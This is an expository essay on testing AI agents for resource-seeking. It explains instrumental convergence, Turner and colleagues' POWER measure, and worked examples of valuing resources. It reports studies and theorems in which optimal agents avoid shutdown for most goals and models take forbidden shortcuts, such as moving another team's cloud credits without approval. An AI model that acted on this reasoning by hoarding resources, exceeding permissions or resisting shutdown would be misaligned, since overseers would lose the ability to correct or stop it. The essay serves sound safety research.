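# Measuring Whether Acquiring Resources Pays in an Agent's Environment

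## Why a test for resource-seeking needs to know what resources are worth

Resource-seeking is an agent's tendency to gather more money, computing time, access rights, tools or other means than its task needs. AI safety researchers worry about it because an AI system with large means of its own would be harder to correct or stop. An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions on its own, now usually chosen by a large language model. To test for resource-seeking, researchers place an agent in a sandbox, a contained simulated setting such as a file system, a shop or a market. They give the agent a job, leave some resource within reach, and record whether the agent takes it.

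A record of what an agent did is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose an agent has to sort a company's invoices. Its account holds enough cloud credits for the job, and a shared pool holds several hundred more that nobody has claimed. The agent sorts the invoices and leaves the pool alone. It may be restrained, or it may have failed to work out what the credits could buy. It's also possible that the sandbox offers nothing worth buying, in which case even a strongly resource-seeking agent would have left the credits. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to know what the credits were worth in that sandbox, which the experimenter can in principle calculate without running the agent.

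### Four cases

Taking a resource "pays" when it leaves the agent better placed to reach its goal than its best alternative would have, after accounting for what the agent uses up or loses by taking it. There are four possible cases, since taking the resource may or may not pay and the agent may or may not take it.

| | The agent takes the resource | The agent leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking it pays | The agent is competent at pursuing some goal. Whether the taking was objectionable depends on its instructions. | The agent is restrained, or did not see the use of the resource. The observer needs separate evidence of ability. |
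| Taking it does not pay | The agent made a mistake, misread the setting, or values the resource for its own sake. | The observer learns nothing about restraint. |

The bottom right cell is misleading because it looks like a pass. A restrained agent leaves worthless credits alone, but so does a grasping agent that reasons well, so the observation doesn't help distinguish them. An experimenter who used only sandboxes of this kind would pass every competent agent, including the grasping ones.

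*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts a well-known small experiment in which an agent collected resources that did not benefit it. The agent had learned to open chests with keys, but in new surroundings with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a modern language model would do anything so crude, since any of them can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. That is probably right about the keys, but there is now fairly direct evidence that a model can explain a principle without acting on it.

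*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) treats a reusable tool as an investment. An agent meets 60 problems in a row from eight families and may build tools for only three families. Three families recur often, roughly 13 to 23 times each, and the other five are rare, so the best plan is to pass on a family the first time it appears and build a tool when it comes back. When Wang and Xu presented the problem as a game of keeping or passing coloured balls, four commercial models mostly waited, and only 4% to 28% of their commitments came the first time a family appeared. When the same sequences called for writing scripts, the figure was 88% to 100%, although waiting was still the best plan. An observer might have called the models grasping after seeing only the scripts, or prudent after seeing only the balls, but neither description fits their behaviour in both versions.

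Inability also makes it hard to interpret an agent's failure to take a profit. In *OutfitterBench* (2026), where agents manage a simulated business for a season, a fixed rule created about 1,120 yuan of value on average and beat four language models (Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Opus) in both simulated worlds. If one of those models forgoes a profitable purchase, poor management is a more likely explanation than restraint about acquiring resources.

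Researchers who study models' motives have reached a similar view. *Model Incrimination* starts from the premise that a worrying action can have a benign cause, such as confusion, so behaviour alone does not establish misalignment. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, warn that when an environment contains confounds, an investigation tends to stop at them and never reach the motives. A resource of unknown worth is one such confound.

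### States, actions and value

Calculating what a resource is worth requires a description of the world exact enough to compute with, usually a Markov decision process. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook explains these processes with examples such as a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office.

The robot's situation at any moment is its state, which here is either high battery or low battery. Its actions in either state are to search for cans or to stand still and wait for someone to bring one. On a low battery, it can also go back to its base and recharge. Transitions are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, given the action. A search on a high battery may leave the battery high or run it down to low. A search on a low battery may run it flat, and then a person has to rescue the robot. "Markov"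 means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

The environment consists of states, actions and transitions, with no goal yet. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls this a rewardless Markov decision process. Keeping the goal separate lets us later ask how the same environment looks to agents with different goals. A goal, or reward function, assigns a number to each state or outcome, such as 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward for each step of delay. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts toward the robot's choice, and later rewards count more as γ approaches 1.

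The optimal value of a state is the most discounted reward that any policy can expect to collect from there. It obeys the Bellman equation, which in words runs as follows. The optimal value of a state is the reward that the best action brings at once, plus the discounted optimal value of the state it leads to, averaged over the states it might lead to. In symbols:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, V^*_R(s')\,\bigr]$$

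Here $s$ is the present state, $a$ an action, $s'$ a possible next state, $T$ the transition probability and $R$ the reward. Although the value appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest right-hand side behaves optimally. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* call this result the fundamental theorem of the subject. A computer can find the solution by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side until the values converge.

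The textbook leaves most of the robot's numbers open, so we choose some here. Searching brings two cans per step and waiting brings one. A search on a high battery leaves it high half the time. A search on a low battery brings two cans half the time and ends in a rescue the other half. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value is about 13.8 on a high battery and 12.4 on a low one, where the best move is to recharge. The next best move on a low battery is to wait a step and then act optimally, which is worth about 12.2. Charge is the resource here, and recharging now instead of waiting a step gains the robot about a quarter of a can.

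That figure depends on the battery level, γ and the robot's goal. On a high battery, the same trip to the base would waste a step and leave the robot about 1.4 cans worse off (the textbook calls it "foolish" and leaves it out of the robot's options). On a low battery, if γ were below two thirds instead of 0.9, the robot would do better to wait for people to bring it cans. And if the goal changed so that a step of searching brought no more reward than a step of waiting, recharging would never be worthwhile, whatever the value of γ.

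Nothing about the office changed in the last two variations, so the environment alone doesn't determine whether charge is worth fetching. To answer that, one has to specify a goal and a discount factor, or find a way to make claims about many goals at once.

### The instrumental convergence claim

Nobody can confidently name the goals of many AI systems. Training may have produced a goal the developers didn't intend, and a language model does not include its reward function. The expectation that such systems will gather resources anyway goes back to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. A drive in this sense is a tendency that is present unless something explicitly counteracts it. A later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives*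 (2013), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess, which would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) put the general claim as the instrumental convergence thesis: certain things make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, across a great variety of goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

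Bostrom argues that the value of resources depends on what an agent can do with them, and so on its technology, though readers often take the thesis to mean that more is always better. Acquiring resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that lack an easy way to get them or turn them into something useful, and the same may hold for agents with equally powerful competitors. Conversely, an agent that wants only 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources indefinitely to recheck its count, if acquiring them had no downside.

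Bostrom's treatment of knowledge is even closer to what a tester needs. In formal models, the value of information is the expected value of the best decisions made with it minus the expected value of the best decisions made without it. Information that will never change a decision is worth nothing. Bostrom illustrates an asset no longer worth maintaining with the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A tester can value cloud credits by the same subtraction. If no decision open to the agent would go better with 600 credits than with 100, the extra 500 are worth nothing to it, whatever they would sell for elsewhere.

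So even if the thesis is true, a tester cannot infer from it whether acquiring resources helps an agent in a particular sandbox, because the thesis is about a wide range of situations. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power helps with most goals, but also proves that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about its goals. Where no such ranking exists, a tester cannot use the general claim to predict what the agent will do.

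### Useful for the task, useful for most goals, permitted

An agent also may not pursue resources even if they would help it. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's thesis claims both that certain things would help with a wide range of goals and that a wide range of agents will pursue them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no danger of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that resources are useful supports only the first claim. Supporting the second requires observing an agent or knowing in some other way what it values.

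A test meant to supply that observation has to separate three questions: whether the resource would help with the assigned task, whether it would help with most of the goals an agent might have, and whether the agent is allowed to take it.

The answers vary independently. The password to a folder of missing invoices helps an agent sort invoices and do very little else. The account already holds enough credits for the invoices, so the spare credits in the shared pool don't help with that job, but they would help with many other goals if the sandbox lets an agent spend them on anything. The company may have put either one off limits, or neither. An agent that takes the forbidden password is breaking a rule to do its job. That may be bad, but it is weak evidence that the agent seeks resources in general. An agent that empties the pool has taken something its job didn't require, which is much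 closer to what people fear. It is closer still if the credits could serve other goals, because if they couldn't, the agent most likely made a mistake.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied permission and usefulness separately in simulated workplace tasks where each job has an official route and a shortcut. In one task, the shortcut is to move cloud credits from another team without the finance department's approval. When the shortcut was useful but forbidden, ten language models took it in 4 of 210 runs. Permitting it raised the rate by 6.2 percentage points. When it stayed permitted but no longer helped, the rate fell by 7.6 points, to almost nothing. Models therefore respond to both factors, and a test that varies them together cannot show which one it has measured. However, these experiments only tested usefulness for the assigned job. The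 instrumental convergence thesis is about usefulness across many final goals, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues state that such behaviour does not by itself confirm it.

Formal measures of a resource's worth apply only to the first two questions. For the assigned task, one solves the Bellman equation and compares the value of having the resource with the value of not having it. To judge whether the resource is useful for most goals, one has to average over goals, as Turner and colleagues do with their measure, POWER. Neither calculation includes permission, because the transitions record what happens if the agent takes the credits, not whether anyone agreed to it.

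A designer can write a penalty for forbidden actions into the reward function, but the result then depends on the size of the penalty they chose. Enforcement, by contrast, is part of the environment. If an auditor would notice the missing credits and freeze the account, the transitions include the freeze, and the computed worth of the credits falls. If the rule remains but the auditor is removed, forbidden credits are worth exactly as much as permitted ones.

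## Average optimal value over many goals

Turner and colleagues start from the everyday idea of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense because it helps with most goals, while a prisoner has little power because most plans require leaving the cell. Optimal value measures how well an agent could do at one goal, so averaging it over many goals gives a single number for how well the agent's situation lets it achieve goals in general.

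One number might summarise many goals because the abilities needed to achieve them often go together. Turner told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that an agent able to do one thing is often able to do another. A dead agent can do neither, and being faster probably helps with both. Turner first relied on this connection in an earlier project on limiting the side effects of AI systems. There was no formal account of it then, and the work on power began as an attempt to provide one.

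### Drawing goals and averaging

To compute the average, one fixes the environment and the discount factor γ and then chooses a goal distribution, which is the set of goals to average over and the weight of each. Turner and colleagues use a very simple distribution in their worked example. Every state gets its own reward, a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and no connection between one state's number and another's. A goal is then just a list of numbers, one per state. (Reward here depends only on which state the agent is in, a simpler arrangement than the Bellman equation allows.)

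The next step is to draw one such list, solve the Bellman equation for it, and write down the optimal value of every state. Then one draws another list, solves again, and keeps going. The mean of all the optimal values recorded for a state is its average optimal value:

$$V^*_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the goal distribution, and the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over goals $R$ drawn from it.

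The agent in this calculation learns its goal before it acts and follows an optimal policy for that goal. If it had to choose one policy before learning the goal, it would receive an average of 1/2 per step whichever policy it chose and wherever it started, because every state's reward averages 1/2. So with goals of this kind, any difference in average optimal value between two states comes from the agent's ability to choose a route that suits its goal.

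### From average value to POWER

One fault of average optimal value as a measure of power is that it includes the reward of the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer change. If the agent can go to exactly the same places from two states, but most goals reward being in only one of them, that state has a higher average optimal value even though the agent can do no more from it.

The other fault is that the number grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. An agent that collects 1/2 at every step has a total discounted reward of $\tfrac12(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}$. That is 5 when γ is 0.9, 50 when it is 0.99 and 500 when it is 0.999, although the agent's situation has not changed.

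POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues propose, corrects both:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward of the current state. The remaining rewards start one step later, so each is multiplied by at least one factor of γ. Dividing by γ removes one factor, which leaves the rewards from the next step onward with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ makes them add up to 1.

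POWER is the weighted average reward per step that an agent can expect, from the next step on, if it learns its goal and then acts optimally. Nearer steps get more weight, and the weights add up to 1. POWER therefore has the same units as reward, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, however patient the agent is.

A moderate sample of goals is enough to estimate POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample mean is likely to be from the true mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, the formula implies that about 740 goals are enough to estimate a state's POWER to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 18,500 are enough for 0.01. The number of states doesn't affect how many goals are needed, but it does affect how long it takes to solve the environment for each goal, which is the difficulty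 in large worlds.

### A dead end and two rooms

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with an environment of eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can't leave either room once inside. The right room has two states, and the agent can stay in either one or move between them. The left room also has two states, but the agent can stay only in the lower one. If it moves to the upper one, it has to return on the next move.

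An agent that shuts down can never leave that state, so at every step it collects the reward $r$ that its goal assigns to shutdown. The POWER of shutdown is therefore the average of $r$ over goals, which is 1/2 when $r$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

In the right room, suppose the agent is in the lower state when it learns its goal. It looks at the two rewards, goes to the better state (or stays, if it is already there), and collects the higher reward at every step from then on. Its POWER is therefore the expected maximum of two draws. One draw falls below a value $x$ with probability $x$, and two independent draws both fall below $x$ with probability $x^2$. The probability density of the larger draw is the derivative of $x^2$, which is $2x$, so its mean is

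$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

For a single draw, the density is 1 and the same calculation gives $\int_0^1 x\,dx = \tfrac12$, which is the dead end's score. For $n$ draws, the result is $n/(n+1)$.

The left room takes a little more work. Call the lower state's reward $a$ and the upper state's reward $b$, and let the agent start in the lower state. If $a$ is higher, the agent stays and collects $a$, $a$, $a$, $a$ and so on. If $b$ is higher, it goes back and forth and collects $b$, $a$, $b$, $a$. So on odd-numbered steps it always gets the larger of the two rewards, which averages 2/3, and on even-numbered steps it always gets $a$, which averages 1/2. Odd steps carry a share $1/(1+\gamma)$ of the total weight and even steps carry $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, so

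$$\text{POWER} = \frac{\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

This is close to 2/3 for a very impatient agent, which gives little weight to having to step back down. It falls toward 7/12, about 0.583, as γ approaches 1.

| Where the agent is | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 5.0 | 50.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
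| Left room, lower state | 5.8 | 58.3 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Right room, lower state | 6.5 | 66.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

These are averages, and the ordering can differ for individual goals. For a third of goals, the dead end's reward is the highest of three independent draws, so an agent is better off in the dead end than in the right room.

Tarsney formalises power without averaging over goals. On the simplest of his definitions, one position confers more power than another if the agent can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other position, and others too. A position that is better in this sense is at least as good for every goal. But this definition doesn't rank the right room against the dead end, because an agent in the right room can never reach the dead end. POWER ranks them only because the goal distribution treats all states alike, so any two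 options count for more than any other single option. That assumption is substantial, and the choice of goal distribution needs its own defence.

### The highest and lowest possible scores

No policy can do better than collect the highest reward in the environment at every step, so POWER never exceeds the expected value of that reward, as Turner and colleagues prove. A state reaches this limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step, with certainty, and can stay in any state once there. With $n$ states and evenly drawn rewards, the limit is $n/(n+1)$. In the environment with two rooms, the limit is 8/9, and POWER in the right room is well below that because the agent can reach only two of the eight states from there.

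Turner shows that POWER cannot fall below the mean reward of a single state when every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. If that distribution is continuous and γ is strictly between 0 and 1, a state has this minimum POWER only when the agent has no choices from there on. For rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a POWER of 1/2 therefore means the agent has no control over the future. The right room's POWER is 1/6 higher because the agent can choose between two options there.

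The scale is also compressed near the top. Moving from one lasting option to two raises POWER by 1/6, but moving from nine to ten raises it by 1/110. An agent that already has a hundred states where it could settle gains almost no POWER from a resource that opens up another hundred. A sandbox with many options may therefore show tiny differences in POWER even between positions that a person would consider very different. The compression comes from the evenly drawn rewards, because the best of a hundred such numbers is already close to 1. If each goal instead rewards only one randomly chosen state, POWER rises in proportion to the number of states where the agent could settle, so the hundredth option adds as much as the second.

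*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) raises a different objection, that POWER mixes control with luck. A state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER, even though the agent has no control over the outcome. Subtracting $R(s)$ doesn't fix this, since it removes only the current step's reward. If the dead end's reward always fell between 0.9 and 1 while the other states kept their usual range, the dead end would score 0.95 and the right room 0.67.

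The objection doesn't apply to the worked example, where every state's reward comes from the same distribution and a position without choices scores exactly 1/2. It does apply when someone replaces the random rewards with more plausible goals, because those goals favour some states over others. One could correct for this by subtracting what the agent would collect under the best single policy fixed before it learned its goal. A dead end that happens to have a high reward would then score zero. But the subtraction would also remove any real advantage that helps with every goal in the same way, without a change of plan, and many resources help like this.

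### How patience changes the score

At γ = 0, POWER equals the expected reward of the best next move, so a position with many immediate successors has high POWER even if they all lead to the same state afterward. As γ approaches 1, the states the agent passes through on the way stop mattering, and POWER depends on which states the agent can eventually stay in or cycle through.

The ranking of two positions can therefore reverse as γ changes. Suppose an agent holds a voucher that it must exchange on its next move for one of three prizes, after which it ends up in a dead end. The best of three draws averages 3/4 and the dead end averages 1/2, so the voucher's POWER is $\tfrac34(1-\gamma)+\tfrac12\gamma$. When γ is below 1/3, this is more than the 2/3 of the right room, and a tester would conclude that grabbing the voucher seeks more power than entering the room. When γ is above 1/3, the tester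 would conclude the opposite. POWER changes continuously with γ, and for evenly drawn rewards the ranking of states stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, as Turner notes.

Patience also determines how much a delay reduces POWER. Turner shows that if an agent must make $k$ forced moves before reaching a good position, its POWER is a weighted average of the mean reward (weight $1-\gamma^k$) and the good position's POWER (weight $\gamma^k$). With ten forced moves before the right room, the score drops from 0.667 to 0.558 at γ = 0.9, which removes most of the room's advantage over a dead end, but only to 0.651 at γ = 0.99. A resource that takes ten steps to install is thus worth much less to an impatient agent than to a patient one, even if it works equally well for both afterwards.

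### Resources an agent can pick up at any time

Turner and colleagues prove one result about POWER that bears directly on resources. Take two states $s$ and $s'$, and suppose the agent can get from each to the other in one step with certainty. Let every reward lie between $b$ and $c$. Then

$$\bigl|\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)-\text{POWER}(s',\gamma)\bigr| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma).$$

Suppose $s$ has higher POWER than $s'$. An agent in $s'$ can step to $s$ and then do whatever it would have done from there. The step yields a reward of at least $b$, weighted by $1-\gamma$, and everything afterwards is weighted by $\gamma$. So the POWER of $s'$ is at least $(1-\gamma)b+\gamma\,\text{POWER}(s)$, and the gap between the two is at most $(1-\gamma)(\text{POWER}(s)-b)$. Since POWER can't exceed the highest possible reward $c$, the gap is at most $(1-\gamma)(c-b)$.

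The right-hand side shrinks to nothing as γ approaches 1, but that is partly an effect of the rescaling, because POWER is an average per step and a one-off gain disappears in a long average. To express the gap as total discounted reward, one divides by the factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ that the definition put in. The bound becomes

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(c-b)(1-\gamma) = \gamma\,(c-b).$$

Excluding the reward of the agent's current state, being in the better state adds at most γ times the difference between the best and worst rewards of a single step, so the advantage never exceeds one step's reward range, however patient the agent is. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, it is at most 0.99, while an agent in the right room can expect a total reward of about 66.

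Now let $s$ be the state in which an agent holds a resource and $s'$ the same state without it. Suppose the agent that sorts invoices can move cloud credits from the shared pool into its account with one command and return them with another, and that nobody else ever uses the pool. Many goals may require the credits, but an agent without them can get them with one command, so holding them now is worth at most one step's reward. A patient agent therefore loses almost nothing by leaving the pool alone until it needs the credits, and a tester who watches it do so learns very little about its restraint.

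The agent might lose a great deal if the pool were removed from the sandbox, but it loses almost nothing by waiting to draw on a pool that stays there. Its reason to take something now comes from whatever would make it harder to take later, such as other users draining the pool, a rising price or a closing time.

Slow acquisition has a similar but weaker effect. If the agent needs $k$ steps to fetch the resource instead of one, the same argument limits the resource's advantage in POWER to $(c-b)(1-\gamma^k)$. For a resource twenty steps away, with rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 0.02 at γ = 0.999 but 0.18 at γ = 0.99, which is larger than the difference between the right room and a dead end. At γ = 0.99, the bound therefore rules out very little, and a tester has to compute the actual values.

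Whether taking a resource benefits an agent depends only on the route from not having it to having it. The route back limits how much the agent can lose by having it. If an agent can acquire something at any time but never get rid of it, such as a binding contract, holding it may leave the agent much worse off, and a patient agent has good reason to wait.

Turner also proves a version for whole environments. If the agent can eventually reach every state from every other, all states have the same POWER at γ = 1. POWER at γ = 1 falls only when the agent permanently loses access to some long-run outcome. A sufficiently patient agent therefore gains almost no POWER from acquiring anything in a sandbox where it can eventually undo everything.

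That is slightly at odds with Turner and colleagues' conjecture that the optimal policies of very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for the step from keeping options open to accumulating resources. The conjecture is compatible with the earlier claim if other agents can take resources permanently, because waiting is then no longer safe. But it then depends on rivalry or some other source of irreversible loss, and a tester cannot assume that a given sandbox contains either.

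The guarantee also fails in many sandboxes where taking a resource looks reversible. If the job has a deadline, the time is part of the state. An agent without credits at noon can get them by 12:01, but it can't return to noon, so the noon states with and without credits can't reach each other and the proof doesn't apply. A one-step delay may still make very little difference when there is plenty of time left, but if sorting the invoices needs the credits and every remaining step, the agent can no longer finish the job.

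## From the value of a state to the worth of a resource

Average optimal value and POWER both assign values to states, and a state includes whatever the agent holds. The obvious way to estimate the worth of a resource is therefore to subtract the value of a state without it from the value of an otherwise identical state with it. The difference can be exactly what an agent should be willing to give up for the resource, or it can have the wrong sign, depending on whether the agent knows its goal when it decides whether to acquire the resource and on what else it could do with the time.

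### A key and four boxes

Suppose a room holds four boxes, two unlocked and two locked, and a single key opens both locked ones. The agent's goal is to open one particular box, and each box is equally likely to be the target. Opening the target on turn 1 would earn a reward of 1, and the reward is multiplied by 0.9 for each turn of delay. Fetching the key and opening a box each take one turn.

First, suppose the agent learns its goal only after turn 1. On turn 1 it can only fetch the key or wait. If it fetches the key, it can open any box on turn 2, so it collects 0.9 whatever the goal is. If it waits, it collects 0.9 when the goal is an unlocked box, but 0.81 when the goal is a locked box, because it has to fetch the key on turn 2 and open the box on turn 3. Waiting yields 0.855 on average, so the key is worth 0.9 − 0.855 = 0.045.

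This is small because the key stays on its hook. Suppose instead that a caretaker removes the key after turn 1. An agent that waited collects 0.9 if its box is unlocked and nothing if it is locked, for an average of 0.45. The key is now worth 0.45, ten times as much as before, although it opens the same two boxes.

Turner and colleagues use a similar arrangement to motivate average optimal value. Their agent receives a series of tasks from a known distribution, with an idle period between tasks that is long enough for it to reach any state. The agent does best to spend that period moving to the state with the highest average optimal value. Turner also studies a game in which a human tells an AI system its objective only after the system has started to act, and the system does best by maximising its expected performance over the plausible objectives. Subtracting averages is right in settings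 like these because the agent has to choose one action for all the goals it might have.

### Three quantities

A tester can compute three different quantities for the key. One is the gain in average optimal value from holding it:

$$G = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[V^*_R(s_{\text{with}}) - V^*_R(s_{\text{without}})\bigr]$$

The two states are those the agent could be in on the turn after its choice, with and without the resource. Counted from turn 2, an agent with the key can expect 1, and an agent without it can expect 0.95 if the key is still on its hook. Multiplying the difference of 0.05 by γ gives its value on turn 1, which is again 0.045.

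The other two quantities are based on the worth of the resource for a single goal $R$:

$$W_R = Q^*_R(s,\text{take}) - \max_{a\neq\text{take}} Q^*_R(s,a)$$

Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the value of doing $a$ now and acting optimally for $R$ from then on. $W_R$ is positive if taking the resource is better than every other action available this turn, and negative if another action is better. The share of goals with a positive $W_R$ is the share for which acquiring the resource is the best next action. Turner and colleagues call the probability that an action is optimal for a randomly drawn goal its optimality probability. The gain for the assigned goal is $W_R$ when $R$ is the goal the tester gave the agent.

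When the goal comes late and the key stays on its hook, $W_R$ is 0.09 for each locked box and 0 for each unlocked one. Fetching the key is strictly best for two goals and ties with waiting for the other two, so the share is one half if ties don't count and 1 if they do. Turner and colleagues mostly avoid ties by drawing rewards from continuous distributions, where two options almost never have exactly the same value. A tester with a short list of jobs will often have ties and has to report how they counted them.

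The four values of $W_R$ average 0.045, which equals $G$. The average matches $G$ because waiting is the only alternative to fetching, so comparing the two actions gives the same result as comparing the states they lead to.

### When the agent already knows its goal

Now suppose the agent knows its goal from the start and can open boxes from turn 1. If its box is unlocked, it can open the box at once for a reward of 1. Fetching the key first would bring only 0.9, a loss of 0.1. If its box is locked, fetching the key at once brings 0.9. Its best alternative is to waste a turn and then fetch the key, which brings 0.81, or nothing if the caretaker has removed the key by then.

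| | Key stays | Key disappears after turn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in average optimal value from holding the key ($G$) | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Share of goals for which fetching is the best next action | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Worth of fetching if the assigned box is unlocked | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Worth of fetching if the assigned box is locked | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Average worth of fetching over the four goals | −0.005 | 0.4 |

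The three quantities now lead to different conclusions. With a key that stays, $G$ is positive, which suggests that an agent should fetch it. But the share is evenly split, and an agent whose assigned box is unlocked should not fetch the key. The average worth of fetching is slightly negative.

$G$ has not changed, because on turn 2 an agent is still better placed with the key than without it. But $G$ compares fetching the key on turn 1 with doing nothing on that turn, and an agent with an unlocked box would have finished its job by then. $G$ therefore leaves out what the agent gives up by fetching the key.

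Whether one averages before or after the agent chooses also makes a difference. Suppose the agent can open boxes from turn 1 but still learns its goal only after turn 1. It might guess and open one of the unlocked boxes. It is right a quarter of the time and collects 1. Otherwise it goes on to collect 0.9 for the other unlocked box or 0.81 for a locked one, so guessing is worth (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.81)/4 = 0.88. Fetching the key is worth 0.9, so every agent in this position should fetch it. Only half of the agents that know their goals should. In symbols, one calculation takes the best of the averages and the other takes the average of the bests:

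$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[Q^*_R(s,a)\bigr] = 0.9 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[\max_a Q^*_R(s,a)\bigr] = 0.95$$

The difference of 0.05 is the value of hearing the goal one turn sooner, which is the value of information in Bostrom's sense. An agent without that information recovers part of the loss by fetching a key it may not need. Giving an agent a clear job at the start of an episode therefore removes one good reason for it to gather general-purpose resources, unless it expects more jobs to follow.

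### What the share of goals leaves out

When the key disappears after turn 1, its worth for a locked box rises from 0.09 to 0.9, but the share stays at one half. The share depends only on the sign of $W_R$, so it is the same whether a resource barely helps or the job is impossible without it.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an example about shutdown. An agent can settle permanently in any of eleven states, one of which is being shut down. If every state's reward comes independently from the same distribution, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. A sufficiently patient agent therefore avoids shutdown for ten goals out of eleven. If the agent will be shut down unless it acts to prevent it, prevention is still optimal for ten goals out of eleven, however complicated the preventive action is. This result depends on letting γ approach 1, where any fixed delay stops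 mattering. For an agent with a given γ below 1, a long enough preventive procedure would lose more reward than it gains for many of those goals.

The share also does not predict how many trained agents will take the resource. Turner and colleagues expect the gap between optimal and learned policies to seriously limit how far their theory applies. They describe a view in which a reward function supplies updates to an agent during training, and the trained agent does not necessarily maximise it.

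### The break-even cost

So far, fetching the key has only taken time. Suppose the agent also loses $k$ units of reward if it fetches the key on turn 1. The break-even cost is the value of $k$ at which fetching and not fetching are equally good. When the goal comes late and the key stays, fetching yields 0.9 − $k$ and waiting yields 0.855, so the break-even cost is 0.045. If the key disappears, the break-even cost is 0.45.

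When the agent knows its goal, each goal has its own break-even cost, equal to $W_R$. For an unlocked box it is −0.1, so the agent would have to receive at least 0.1 for fetching the key to be worthwhile. For a locked box it is 0.09 if the key stays and 0.9 if it disappears. The share of goals for which fetching the key is worthwhile at a given charge is the share whose break-even cost is higher than that charge. With a key that disappears, the share is one half at any charge from 0 up to 0.9, and zero above that. With a key that stays, it drops to zero at 0.09. A tester who computes the share at many charges can therefore see how much the key is worth, which the share at a single charge doesn't show, and can compare that with the charge at which a language model stops buying.

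The answer also depends on whether the agent can avoid the charge by waiting. In the calculations above, the charge applied only if the agent fetched the key on turn 1. Suppose instead that it applies whenever the agent fetches the key, and that a charge on turn 2 is multiplied by 0.9. When the goal comes late, an agent that waits incurs the charge only if it turns out to need the key, and then a turn later, so waiting yields 0.855 − 0.45$k$. Fetching the key on turn 1 yields 0.9 − $k$, so the break-even charge is about 0.082 instead of 0.045.

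The change is much larger for an agent that already knows its box is locked. Fetching the key now nets 0.9 − $k$, and fetching it a turn later nets 0.9 times that amount. Fetching now is therefore better at every price below 0.9, whereas a surcharge of only 0.09 for fetching on turn 1 would have been enough to make the agent wait. If a tester reports that an agent paid 0.3 for the key, the purchase was sensible if 0.3 was a standing price but a mistake if it was a surcharge.

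An agent can also pay in delay, and then the break-even point is a discount factor. Turner and colleagues compare a state from which an agent can go at once to either of two permanent states with one from which it must wait a turn before choosing among three. With evenly drawn rewards, the third option is worth the wait if

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma) + \tfrac34\gamma > \tfrac23,$$

which holds when γ is above 2/3.

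Every figure in this section assumes that the agent makes the best use of what it takes. Turner and colleagues note that this can be odd, since some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win. For agents with limited knowledge, they define a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows. An agent that knew of only one of the key's two locks would gain half as much by fetching the key early, 0.0225 instead of 0.045. A weaker agent can also gain more from a resource, as a calculator is worth more to someone who can't multiply. A break-even cost computed from optimal values is therefore not an upper limit on what a weaker agent should give up for a resource.

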